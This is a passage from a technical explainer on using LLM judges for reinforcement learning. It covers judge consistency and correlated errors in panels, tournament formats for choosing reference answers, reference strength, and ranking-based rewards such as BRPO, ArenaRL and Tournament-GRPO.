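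A judge can also be so consistent that repetition reveals almost nothing. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs with temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on the benchmark Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5 and 10%. Three Haiku votes under these conditions would almost always agree, so a unanimity filter would keep almost every pair, including the ones Haiku gets wrong.

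Such consistency does not show that a judge's scores match human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored each answer three times. Llama-3-8B was more consistent than Qwen2.5-7B (97.3% exact consistency versus 92.3%), but its scores agreed less well with human ratings overall. On writing, both judges' scores correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.16 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

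### Panels of different models

Ayyagari's results show that asking a second judge model reveals errors that repeating the first one misses. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, for example because it was the newer version. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 12 of these expectations in all ten runs, but only 8 held up with every judge.

A panel's votes still aren't independent if its members tend to fail on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

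n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0), but as only one vote if they always fail together (φ = 1).

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. 100 people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

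The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, hardly more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

These questions have a fixed set of labels, so they are quite unlike a comparison of two speeches. Kohli's test on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench is closer to such a comparison. The correlation in that test was 0.44, which made the nine judges equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. The panel chose the right answer 92.7% of the time, less often than its best member (95.5%). But a developer can identify the best member only by testing the judges on labelled pairs, and using a panel avoids the risk of picking a bad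 one.

Using models from different companies reduced the correlation between judges' errors only slightly, from about 0.44 for two models from the same company to 0.39. The pair with the highest correlation was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Letting the judges reason before they answered made their errors more alike, and weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy made almost no difference.

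Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 models on three similar tasks. Measured by the models' shared errors, the panel was still worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes.

The study also tested whether a panel's split resembles the split among people, which is more relevant to matters of taste. If 60% of people choose one label and 40% another, a good panel should divide roughly the same way. A small random sample of people would also get the proportions wrong, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. The 32 models came as close to the human proportions as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would, depending on the task. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar models would come only as close as a sample of at most about four people.

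Choosing members better can improve a panel somewhat. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The judges they removed had ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The panels still became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and their errors became more varied, because the strong judges had largely duplicated one another's judgments. Li and colleagues chose the swaps using questions with known labels, so a developer would need some human judgments to do the same.

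### What a consistency filter discards

A unanimity filter can't tell a careless verdict from a close call. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with a judge that is right 90% of the time, and half are so close that it is right only 50% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy is 70%, as in the earlier example. With three votes, 73% of the easy pairs pass the filter but only 25% of the close ones:

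| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that are easy | 50% | 74% |
| Labels that are right, all pairs | 70% | 87% |
| Labels that are right, close pairs | 50% | 50% |

The labels are more accurate on average mainly because easy pairs now make up the large majority. Labels on the close pairs that remain are no better than a coin toss, but they now look as trustworthy as the rest.

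This data gives a judge few examples of the close comparisons it will face late in the policy's training. Jia and colleagues' filters also tended to leave close comparisons out of their judge's training pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues dropped the cases that were too easy.

Keeping only the pairs on which a judge's repeated verdicts all agree does the most harm when that same judge is about to be trained. GRPO gets no training signal from a pair when all the judge's verdicts agree, so the filter keeps exactly the pairs that are useless for GRPO. The filter makes more sense when a stronger judge does the filtering, or when the new judge only has to imitate the written judgments.

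Giving more weight to confident verdicts can also make a test less informative. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two models with about 70 billion parameters vote ten times each on the pairs of answers in a benchmark for reward models. They weighted pairs more heavily when the votes agreed, but this didn't improve the benchmark's predictions of how useful a reward model is for improving a model's answers. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the weighting favoured pairs that are easy for large models. The experiment used votes to weight test questions and didn't test whether voting makes a judge more accurate, so it isn't a reason to doubt majority voting in general.

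A developer could send contested pairs to human annotators instead of discarding them, since annotators' time is wasted on pairs that every judge gets right. If the annotators also disagree, the pair can serve as an example of a tie. A judge that predicts probabilities, such as ByteDance's, could also learn directly from a two-to-one vote. That vote should come from people where possible, because the results of Li and colleagues suggest that a split among models poorly predicts how readers would divide.

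## How does a tournament choose the reference answer, and how strong should it be?

M1's judge compares every rollout for a prompt with the same reference answer, so the choice of reference affects the whole group's rewards. MiniMax chooses the reference with a Swiss tournament, one of several ways to rank candidates by comparing them in pairs. The format determines how many judgments the ranking takes and how much a wrong verdict affects it. But the top-ranked answer isn't necessarily the best reference, because a policy that loses every comparison learns nothing from them.

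### Three tournament formats

Suppose a prompt asks for a bedtime story about a lighthouse, and a developer has collected eight stories, A to H, from different models. A is the best and H the worst, but the developer doesn't know this.

In a round-robin tournament, the judge compares every pair of the eight stories, which takes 28 matches, and the story with the most wins comes first. In single elimination, a story drops out as soon as it loses, so finding a winner takes 7 matches, in rounds of four, two and one.

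In a Swiss tournament, every story plays in every round, and each round pairs stories that have the same number of wins and haven't met yet. Eight stories play three rounds of four matches, or 12 in all. If the judge is always right, one possible draw gives:

| Story | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Wins | Opponents' wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | beat F | beat E | beat B | 3 | 5 |
| B | beat D | beat C | lost to A | 2 | 6 |
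| C | beat G | lost to B | beat D | 2 | 4 |
| E | beat H | lost to A | beat F | 2 | 4 |
| F | lost to A | beat G | lost to E | 1 | 6 |
| D | lost to B | beat H | lost to C | 1 | 4 |
| G | lost to C | lost to F | beat H | 1 | 3 |
| H | lost to E | lost to D | lost to G | 0 | 4 |

B, C and E have two wins each, so the developer needs a tie-break. A common one, which chess players call the Buchholz score, adds up the wins of a story's opponents, because the same record is worth more against stronger opponents. B's opponents won six matches, while C's opponents won four and so did E's, so B comes second. The middle of the ranking is less reliable. E finishes above D, although D is the better story, because D played both B and C while E's two wins came against F and H.

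Recent projects use similar rules. *WATERFALL* (2026) has a judge compare image sequences of candidates' attempts at a task. It runs up to five Swiss rounds and breaks ties by the strength of each candidate's opponents. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) ranks the work of software agents. It compares every pair when there are four or fewer candidates and uses a Swiss schedule when there are five or more.

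A Swiss schedule saves no matches in very small sets. *Reconstruction* (2026), a test of how well models can recover research ideas, runs three Swiss rounds among four candidates without rematches, so every candidate meets every other, as in a round-robin. It judges matches more carefully than most tournaments do. Two models that wrote neither candidate each judge the pair in both orders, giving four votes, and a 3–1 split earns the winner 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

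### One wrong verdict

Suppose the judge wrongly prefers F to A in the first round. In single elimination, A is out and B wins. In the Swiss tournament, A wins its other two matches, but B wins all three of its matches and still finishes first.

The five extra matches improve the rest of the ranking but don't make A more likely to come first. When eight stories play three rounds without draws, exactly one finishes unbeaten, and the matches between unbeaten stories form the same bracket as single elimination. If the judge has an 80% chance of judging each of A's matches correctly, A comes first with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%, in either format.

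A fourth round could pair A with B. If A won, both would have three wins, but the tie-break could still favour B because A's early loss gave it weaker opponents. With one possible set of pairings, B's opponents would have 10 wins in total and A's would have 8.

In the round-robin, A still wins six of its seven matches. B also wins six, but it lost to A, so a developer who breaks the tie by their direct match picks the right story. If only one verdict in the whole tournament is wrong, these are the mistakes that put another story alone in first place:

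| Format | Matches | Mistakes that cost A first place |
|---|---|---|
| Single elimination | 7 | Any of A's three matches |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | Any of A's three matches |
| Round-robin | 28 | Only the match against B |

A mistake between A and B also does the least harm, since B is nearly as good.

The developer could instead judge each elimination match several times and take the majority verdict, as *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) does. Three independent votes would raise accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, and A's chance of winning the tournament from 51% to 72%. This takes 21 judgments, fewer than the round-robin's 28. But repeated votes by one judge are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

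A Swiss tournament is therefore a good choice if the developer will use more of the ranking than just the winner. It also suits judges that can declare draws, which can leave several candidates tied for first. Its weakness is that later pairings depend on early, noisy results. In simulations of collecting people's preferences, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that using half the comparisons for random pairs and half for Swiss pairs worked better, on average, than other splits.

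### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

If the round-robin's one mistake is in the match between A and C, then A, B and C all finish with six wins. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Because these results form a cycle, the direct matches can't break the tie, and no ranking of the three is consistent with all the verdicts.

Chance alone can produce cycles. If a judge compares each pair of three equally good stories and picks the winners at random, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles, so a cycle occurs 25% of the time. A judge can also create a cycle by changing its criteria. It might prefer A to B for its plot, B to C for its language, and C to A for its gentle ending.

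Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. They took sets of three language models and had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the models' answers to AlpacaEval instructions. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order. The researchers averaged the four results into a probability of winning and counted probabilities between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties.

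GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 3.98 to 8.45% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on about 21 to 23%. These figures include milder contradictions, such as A beating B and B beating C while A only ties with C. Without the tie rule, the rates fell to 0.25 to 2.86% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25 to 1.99% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Any three answers therefore rarely form a full cycle, but eight candidates contain 56 sets of three. A round-robin would contain 1.6 cycles on average at a rate of 2.86%, and 0.14 at a rate of 0.25%. The higher rate is probably the better guide for choosing references, because it comes from three models of similar strength, and a developer's candidates will usually all be good.

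Most of the cycles were linked to position bias. GPT-4-Turbo produced 23 full cycles when it judged three similar models, and in 22 of them the order of the answers had changed at least one preference. Averaging over both orders reduced its inconsistencies by 17 to 44% compared with a random order. Having GPT-4-Turbo explain its reasoning first made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the number of full cycles from 23 to 47. When it could also declare ties, its verdicts were inconsistent on 92 instructions, but that count includes milder contradictions that involve a tie.

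However, a lack of cycles doesn't show that a judge is good. GPT-3.5-Turbo had few full cycles, even though the order of the answers affected at least one of its preferences on over 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, made its averaged verdicts consistent.

#### What a round-robin repairs

Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4-Turbo to rank 20 models, with each model serving in turn as the baseline for the others. The win rates, averaged over the instructions, contained no full cycles. But only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of the baseline.

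The same can happen to rollouts in M1's procedure. One story may beat the reference and another lose to it, even though the judge would prefer the losing story in a direct comparison. A different reference could reverse the rewards.

Xu and colleagues avoided depending on one baseline by comparing all pairs of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The fit finds the scores that best explain all the verdicts together. Three models that beat one another in a cycle get equal scores if their other results are the same, and otherwise the other results separate them. The fit doesn't show which verdict in the cycle was wrong, but it keeps any one verdict from deciding the ranking.

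They compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. After a correction for answer length, the single-baseline ranking differed from people's votes on the order of 17 of the 190 pairs of models. The round-robin reduced this modestly, to 13. The length correction had already reduced the single-baseline figure from 35 to 17, so removing length bias helped much more than changing the tournament.

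#### Saving comparisons

A round-robin needs many more matches as the number of contestants grows. Xu and colleagues therefore propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which adds models to the ranking one at a time. A new model first faces a random opponent. After each match, the program updates all the Bradley-Terry scores and picks the next opponent whose score is closest to the new model's. This narrows down the new model's place in the ranking, so it needs only about log₂(M) opponents to join a ranking of M models.

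Ranking 20 models this way takes 65 pairings instead of the 190 in a round-robin, and the ranking agreed with people's votes almost as well as the round-robin's did. For eight contestants, the method would take 15 pairings, compared with 12 for three Swiss rounds and 28 for a round-robin.

These savings may not carry over fully to choosing a reference answer. Each of the pairings averages results over hundreds of instructions, so the outcome is fairly stable and the next opponent is well chosen. A tournament between answers to one prompt has only one instruction per pairing, so a single wrong verdict can match an answer with the wrong opponents.

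### How strong should the reference be?

Even a perfect tournament leaves open which place in the ranking makes the best reference. Suppose a rollout earns 1 for beating the reference and −1 for losing, and each rollout has a probability q of winning. The average reward is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Since the square of the reward is always 1, the variance is:

1 − (2q − 1)² = 4q(1 − q)

The variance is largest when q = 0.5. If the policy almost always wins or almost always loses, the rewards hardly vary, and many groups contain no differences to learn from. For groups of eight with independent verdicts:

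| Chance of beating the reference | Variance of the reward | Groups in which all eight get the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 66% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 43% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.64 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.19 | 66% |

If each rollout has a 5% chance of beating the reference (q = 0.05), a group of eight loses every comparison with a probability of 0.95⁸, or 66%. Every advantage is then zero, so the eight rollouts and eight judgments give the policy no training signal. A reference that is too weak is just as wasteful, because the group often wins every comparison and the advantages are again zero.

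The remaining groups can also mislead training. If one rollout wins and seven lose, GRPO gives the winner an advantage of 2.65. Suppose the reference is so good that no rollout is really better, but the judge errs in 5% of comparisons. About a third of the groups of eight will then contain at least one win, and training will strongly reinforce these mistaken wins.

The rewards need to reflect differences between the rollouts as well as have high variance, since a coin toss also has a variance of 1. An evenly matched reference helps with this too. In the Bradley-Terry model, increasing a rollout's score by 0.5 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62% against an even opponent, but only from 5% to 8% against a very strong one. After accounting for noise, a developer needs about five times as many comparisons with the strong opponent to detect the same small difference in score.

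Draws in M1 reduce this problem because a rollout that comes close to a strong reference can score 0 instead of −1. They also make the reward finer. In a group of eight rollouts, one reference can separate up to 21 of the 28 pairs with draws, compared with at most 16 if only wins and losses are possible (four of each).

### Why the best model makes a poor anchor

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how the strength of the anchor, the one opponent that all the others face, affects rankings of language models. Each of 22 models served as the anchor on 750 prompts from Arena-Hard. Five judge models also compared every pair directly, which gave a full ranking to check the anchor-based rankings against.

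With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The ranking based on it put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full ranking. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst anchor, with 21 pairs in a different order. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, did almost as badly. The rankings based on o3 also had the lowest correlation with human votes, 0.324, compared with 0.581 for the best anchor on that measure.

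The reason is the same as in the table of win probabilities. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts couldn't show which of the other models was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with the smaller o3-mini.

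The result held for all five judges, and the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. But the experiment ranks finished models rather than training them. In training, the equivalent of a mid-ranked model is an answer about as good as the policy's current ones, a level that rises as the policy improves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues likewise warn that the right anchor depends on which models a developer wants to compare and has to change as those models do.

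### Reference strength in training

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, varied the reference while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write long texts. A judge compared each text with a reference, and the reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The references in this test stayed fixed throughout training:

| Source of the references | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
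| Model before reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The model's own answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

Training against the strongest references left the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. Lei and colleagues attribute this to unstable learning, because the model rarely won early in training. Using the model's own answers as references worked almost as well as using Qwen-Plus's, and the small difference could be due to chance. However, the model soon began to beat its own answers most of the time and then stopped improving.

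This is the most direct evidence against automatically using a tournament's winner, since the winner is meant to be the best available answer. The effect was probably larger than usual because Lei and colleagues had selected prompts for which another model's best answer was much better than the policy's, to leave room for improvement. M1 was also a far stronger policy than a 7-billion-parameter model, so it may have beaten even excellent references fairly often.

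A developer can also make a reference effectively stronger or weaker without replacing it. Lei and colleagues always put the policy's text second, where they expected the judge to favour it less. This avoids judging each pair again with the positions switched, and it makes every reference harder to beat. With a first-place bias of 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, a text as good as the reference would win only 40% of the time. This handicap makes sense with a weak reference but would make a strong one even less useful.

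### A reference from the policy's own group

In Writing-Zero, Jia and colleagues introduce Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which picks a random rollout from the current group as a temporary reference and compares the others with it. A rollout that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and otherwise it gets −1. BRPO uses these values without subtracting the group's average or dividing by the standard deviation.

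Jia and colleagues first considered using the best answer from an earlier group as the reference, but they expected the policy to surpass it, so later rollouts would only be compared with a weak answer. Finding the best answer was also a problem, because their judge compares only two texts at a time and they didn't want to add a second reward model to rank a whole group. A random rollout avoids both problems, since it is always at the policy's current level and the chance of beating it is close to 50% on average.

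The disadvantage is that the reference may be an unusually good or bad member of its group. BRPO therefore skips a prompt if the absolute value of the summed rewards is more than 0.6 times the number of rollouts. In a group of 16, the limit is 9.6, so BRPO keeps prompts with 4 to 12 wins. It skips a prompt with 3 wins and 13 losses because the rewards sum to −10.

The filter can discard many prompts. If the judge ranked 16 rollouts perfectly and the reference itself counted as a loss, BRPO would skip 7 prompts in 16, because a reference from the top four or bottom three places would make the group too lopsided. If the judge picked winners at random, BRPO would skip only about 2%. Verdicts can therefore be balanced, and the rewards varied, even when they have nothing to do with quality.

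*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a similar method that picks one rollout at random as the "pivot" and judges every other rollout against it in both orders. With 16 rollouts this takes 30 judgments, whereas judging every pair in both orders would take 240. The pivot's reward is its average score across its comparisons.

#### Is the average advantage zero?

Jia and colleagues skip GRPO's normalization because, they say, BRPO's advantages average zero by design. The reference and any other rollout come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be the better one. If every comparison has a winner and the order of the texts doesn't favour either, a rollout wins half the time and loses half the time, so its average reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

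Ties break this symmetry, because BRPO gives them −1. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a rollout wins 45% of the time and gets −1 the other 55%, so its average reward is −0.1. The judge can give decimal scores, which probably keeps ties rare.

The claim fails more seriously when a rollout has to win every vote, as in the training run with two votes per comparison. Suppose the two votes disagree in a share d of comparisons. The rollout and the reference are equally likely to win both votes, so each does so with a probability of (1 − d)/2, and the average reward is:

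(1 − d)/2 − (1 + d)/2 = −d

If the votes disagree 30% of the time, the average advantage is −0.3. If each vote were a coin toss, it would be −0.5. As the earlier two-vote example showed, even a better rollout can then get a negative advantage on average. Giving split votes a reward of 0 would restore the symmetry, and subtracting the group's average would remove the shift whatever its cause.

Even when the claim holds, it holds only on average over many groups. If the reference is the fifth-best of 16 rollouts and the judge is perfect, four of the other 15 win and eleven lose, so their average advantage is about −0.47. The next group's reference may be weak enough to push the average above zero. These shifts cancel out in the long run, but they make individual updates noisier.

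Jia and colleagues don't compare a random reference with a fixed one. Their main comparison changes both the judge and the algorithm, so it can't show whether BRPO's choice of reference improved Writing-Zero.

### Replacing references during training

A policy that wins 20% of its comparisons with a fixed reference has to improve by about 2.8 points on the Bradley-Terry scale to win 80%. A fixed reference can be useful throughout a run that stays within this range. For longer runs, or runs where the policy starts further behind, a developer could replace the reference along the way.

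Lei and colleagues prepare a list of references for each prompt, ordered from weakest to strongest, and include an answer by the untrained policy so that the policy has a reference it can beat at the start. Whenever the policy's text beats the current reference, they switch to the next stronger one. A Swiss tournament could supply such a list, with its lower-ranked answers serving as the weaker references.

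On three writing benchmarks, the model averaged 82.17 before reinforcement learning, 83.41 after it with no schedule, 83.83 with a fixed schedule of easier and harder data, and 84.49 with references that changed after each win. Just over half of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning itself, and the changing references added about another point. One weakness of the method is that it moves up to the next reference after a single win and never moves back down. A policy with a 20% chance of winning would move up after five attempts on average, sometimes only because of a wrong verdict. Waiting until half the rollouts in a group win would be safer.

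*RankBuffer* (2026) keeps several references for each prompt on an ordered scale, and the judge places each new rollout on that scale. Rollouts in a group can therefore be distinguished even if none beats the strongest reference. The program adds the best rollout placed above the top of the scale, adds one from the middle of any interval that contains three or more, and removes inner references that rollouts are no longer placed next to.

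The developers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts and compared scales that kept changing with scales that they froze after the first pass through the data. The figures are averages over four benchmarks:

| Starting references | Scale keeps changing | Scale frozen after first pass |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a public dataset | 57.27 | 55.01 |
| The policy's own rollouts | 55.34 | 56.54 |

Updating helped when the references came from elsewhere but not when they came from the policy. The difference may be partly chance. Starting with seven of the policy's rollouts instead of four raised the score from 55.34 to 57.24, so other settings mattered about as much as the updates. The same Qwen model judged the answers in both training and the benchmarks, so the scores may reflect its biases.

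The evidence is mixed on how long the policy's own answers stay useful as references. When Lei and colleagues tested fixed references, the policy soon surpassed its own earlier answers and stopped improving, although its final score was close to the best. Frozen rollouts worked well in *RankBuffer*, but each prompt had several of them, and training lasted only 200 steps, which gave the policy less time to surpass them than a longer run would.

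A developer who already has a ranked set of candidates can choose a starting reference by comparing one candidate with just a few trial rollouts from the policy. If the policy loses all ten trials, its chance of winning is probably below about 26%, since a policy with a 26% chance would lose all ten only 5% of the time. The developer can then try a lower-ranked candidate. Ten trials are too few to distinguish a 40% chance from a 60% one, but both are close enough to even for training.

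## Can tournament results serve as the reward directly?

A tournament can also compare the rollouts for a prompt with one another, and the final ranking can supply the rewards without an outside reference answer. BRPO does part of this by picking a random rollout as the reference, but it compares the others only with that one. Agents trained on full rankings have done much better than agents trained on pointwise scores. The main weakness is that a ranking always has a first and a last place, even when all the answers are equally good.

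### From a bracket to a reward

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues rank rollouts with a seeded single-elimination tournament. Suppose the prompt asks for a plan for a weekend trip on a tight budget, and the group has eight rollouts. The policy writes one plan greedily, always choosing the most probable next token, and samples the other seven with some randomness. The judge first compares each sampled plan with the greedy plan and scores both. The greedy plan's score is its average over the seven comparisons. Sorting the eight plans by score gives the seeding.

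The bracket pairs the first seed with the eighth, the second with the seventh, and so on. It puts the top two seeds in opposite halves, so they can't meet before the final. In a random draw, the two best plans would meet in the first round one time in seven, and the loser would finish in the bottom half. Plans that survive longer rank higher, and accumulated scores rank those eliminated in the same round.

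The reward depends only on the final place:

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

N is the number of rollouts, and the winner's rank is 0. The program then computes advantages as in GRPO. With eight rollouts, every group gets the same set:

| Place | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1.53 |
| 2nd | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| 3rd | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 4th | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 5th | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 6th | 0.29 | −0.65 |
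| 7th | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 8th | 0 | −1.53 |

*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) also maps ranks evenly onto a scale from 0 to 1, so that shifts in a reward model's scores don't affect training.

With eight rollouts, seeding and elimination take seven comparisons each, for a total of 14, while comparing every pair takes 28. With 16 rollouts, the tournament takes 30 comparisons and comparing every pair takes 120. ArenaRL judges every comparison in both orders, which doubles the judge calls.

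### Does the format matter?

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each of five tournament formats, using eight rollouts per group. The model had already learned to use travel tools by imitating examples. The test has 50 queries for each of five kinds of request: routes with several stops, searches for nearby places, comparisons of transport, day trips and longer trips. Scores are the percentage of comparisons won against plans by strong commercial models, excluding ties.

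| Format | Comparisons per group | Nearby places | Average of the other four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 29.7 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| Single anchor (the greedy rollout) | 7 | 41.3 | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| Swiss | 12 | 43.0 | 24.6 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 52.4 | 24.6 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 69.9 | 23.2 | 32.5 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 32.9 |

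Zhang and colleagues chose seeded elimination because it nearly matches the round-robin with half the comparisons. But its lead over formats that use fewer comparisons comes entirely from searches for nearby places. On the other four kinds of request, all the formats score within 1.4 points of each other, and seeded elimination scores lowest.

Every format improved the model considerably, which is good evidence that rankings can work as rewards. The evidence for any one format is much weaker because it depends on 50 queries of one kind and one score per format. The low Swiss score is therefore very weak evidence against MiniMax's tournament, especially since that tournament chooses reference answers and doesn't supply the reward.

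### How much did ArenaRL improve the models?

The size of the group mattered more than the format. With seeded elimination, the travel score was 20.8 with two rollouts per group, 32.5 with eight and 41.8 with 16. The main results use 16 rollouts for travel and writing and eight for research reports:

| Training | Travel | Research | Valid research reports | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% | 72.2 |
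| GRPO with pointwise scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% | 73.6 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% | 80.3 |

The writing score averages three benchmarks in which a judge scores each text separately. ArenaRL gains less on writing than on travel or research, but still much more than GRPO does.

One complication in comparing ArenaRL with GRPO on travel and research is that, as mentioned earlier, only ArenaRL's judge saw the agents' reasoning and tool use. A later experiment by largely the same team helps separate the effect of that access from the effect of comparing answers. In *ArenaFlow*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with Pref-GRPO, a method from image generation that compares all pairs. Its judge, like GRPO's, saw only final answers, yet the model scored 32.2 on travel and 47.3 on research. Comparing answers therefore seems to account for more than half of ArenaRL's lead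 over GRPO, and the judge's access to the reasoning may account for much of the rest.

The research scores also count only valid reports, which complicates the comparison. Long searches often filled the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once, before it had written an answer. The GRPO agent finished only 17 of its 100 reports, so its score of 25.2 is based on few cases. If every missing report counted as a loss, GRPO would score about 4 and ArenaRL about 64. That makes ArenaRL's lead larger, but it also means that much of what its agent learned was to finish the report.

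One of the two judges that graded the travel and research tests, Qwen3-Max, had also supplied ArenaRL's training rewards.

### Playing the tournament several times

The results of a single bracket depend heavily on the draw. ArenaRL reduces this dependence with seeding, while *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs several unseeded tournaments and adds up the results. It trains Qwen2.5-7B to search the web and write research reports, with eight rollouts per prompt. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B judges the reports by criteria that GPT-4o wrote for each prompt.

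In the binary version, the program pairs eight reports at random. The winner of each match earns a point and advances, until one report is left. This takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls. In the other version, the judge reads four reports at once and picks two to advance. The eight reports form two groups, the four survivors form one more, and the tournament ends with two winners after 3 calls.

After the last repeat, the program adds up each report's points and rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A report in the required format gets 1 added to its rescaled score.

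These rules reward places differently from ArenaRL's. If the judge were always right, the average points over many repeats would give these rewards, leaving out the one for format:

| True place | ArenaRL's even spacing | Binary tournaments | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 3rd | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 4th | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 5th | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
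| 6th | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 7th | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 8th | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Binary tournaments put the best report far ahead of the second-best because the second-best sometimes meets the best early and is eliminated. Groups of four can't separate the top two reports because both always advance.

#### Results

On Deep Research Bench, a set of demanding research tasks, the untrained model scored 32.13. After two passes through the training data, the tournament-trained models scored:

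| Repeats | Judge calls, binary | Score, binary | Judge calls, groups of four | Score, groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 50.20 | 3 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 14 | 52.96 | 6 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 21 | 47.81 | 9 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 28 | 55.04 | 12 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 56 | 53.84 | 24 | 55.09 |

Comparing all pairs, which takes 28 calls, scored 50.57. GRPO scored 32.14 when the judge gave each report one overall score and 41.20 when it scored each criterion separately. GDPO, which normalizes each part of the reward separately, was the best pointwise method at 50.71. So pointwise scoring can match all-pairs comparison if the developer combines the scores well.

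The best tournament setting beat GDPO by 4.4 points, but that probably overstates the advantage because it compares the best of ten tournament runs, one per setting, with a single GDPO run. The ten settings averaged 51.8, only about a point above GDPO and all pairs, which was also trained only once.

Scores don't rise steadily with the number of repeats, even though more repeats should make the ranking more reliable. Three binary repeats gave the best result after the first pass, 52.28, and one of the worst after the second. Eight repeats with groups of four gave the lowest tournament score after the first pass, 41.17, and the highest after the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that different settings suit different stages of training, but each setting was run only once, so chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

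Running the binary tournament four times takes 28 judge calls, the same number as comparing every pair once. The two methods scored about the same after the first pass (46.33 and 46.25), but the tournaments led by 4.5 points after the second. This is surprising because the tournaments repeat some pairs and miss others. The judge also ran at temperature zero, so a rematch with the responses in the same order would mostly produce the same verdict. If the lead is real, it may come from the much larger reward for first place. A developer could test this by giving the same top-heavy rewards to an all-pairs ranking.

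The number of judge calls is also a poor guide to running time. The first pass took about 11 hours with pointwise scoring and 60 hours with one binary tournament, although the tournament needed one call fewer per prompt. The judge has to read two long reports for each match, and a round can't start until the previous one has finished. Four repeats of the tournament took 73 hours, and comparing all pairs took 89.

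Judging four reports together takes less compute than judging them in pairs, but it may be less reliable. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) found that adding a worse candidate can change which image a judge picks, so the reward it proposes uses only pairs.

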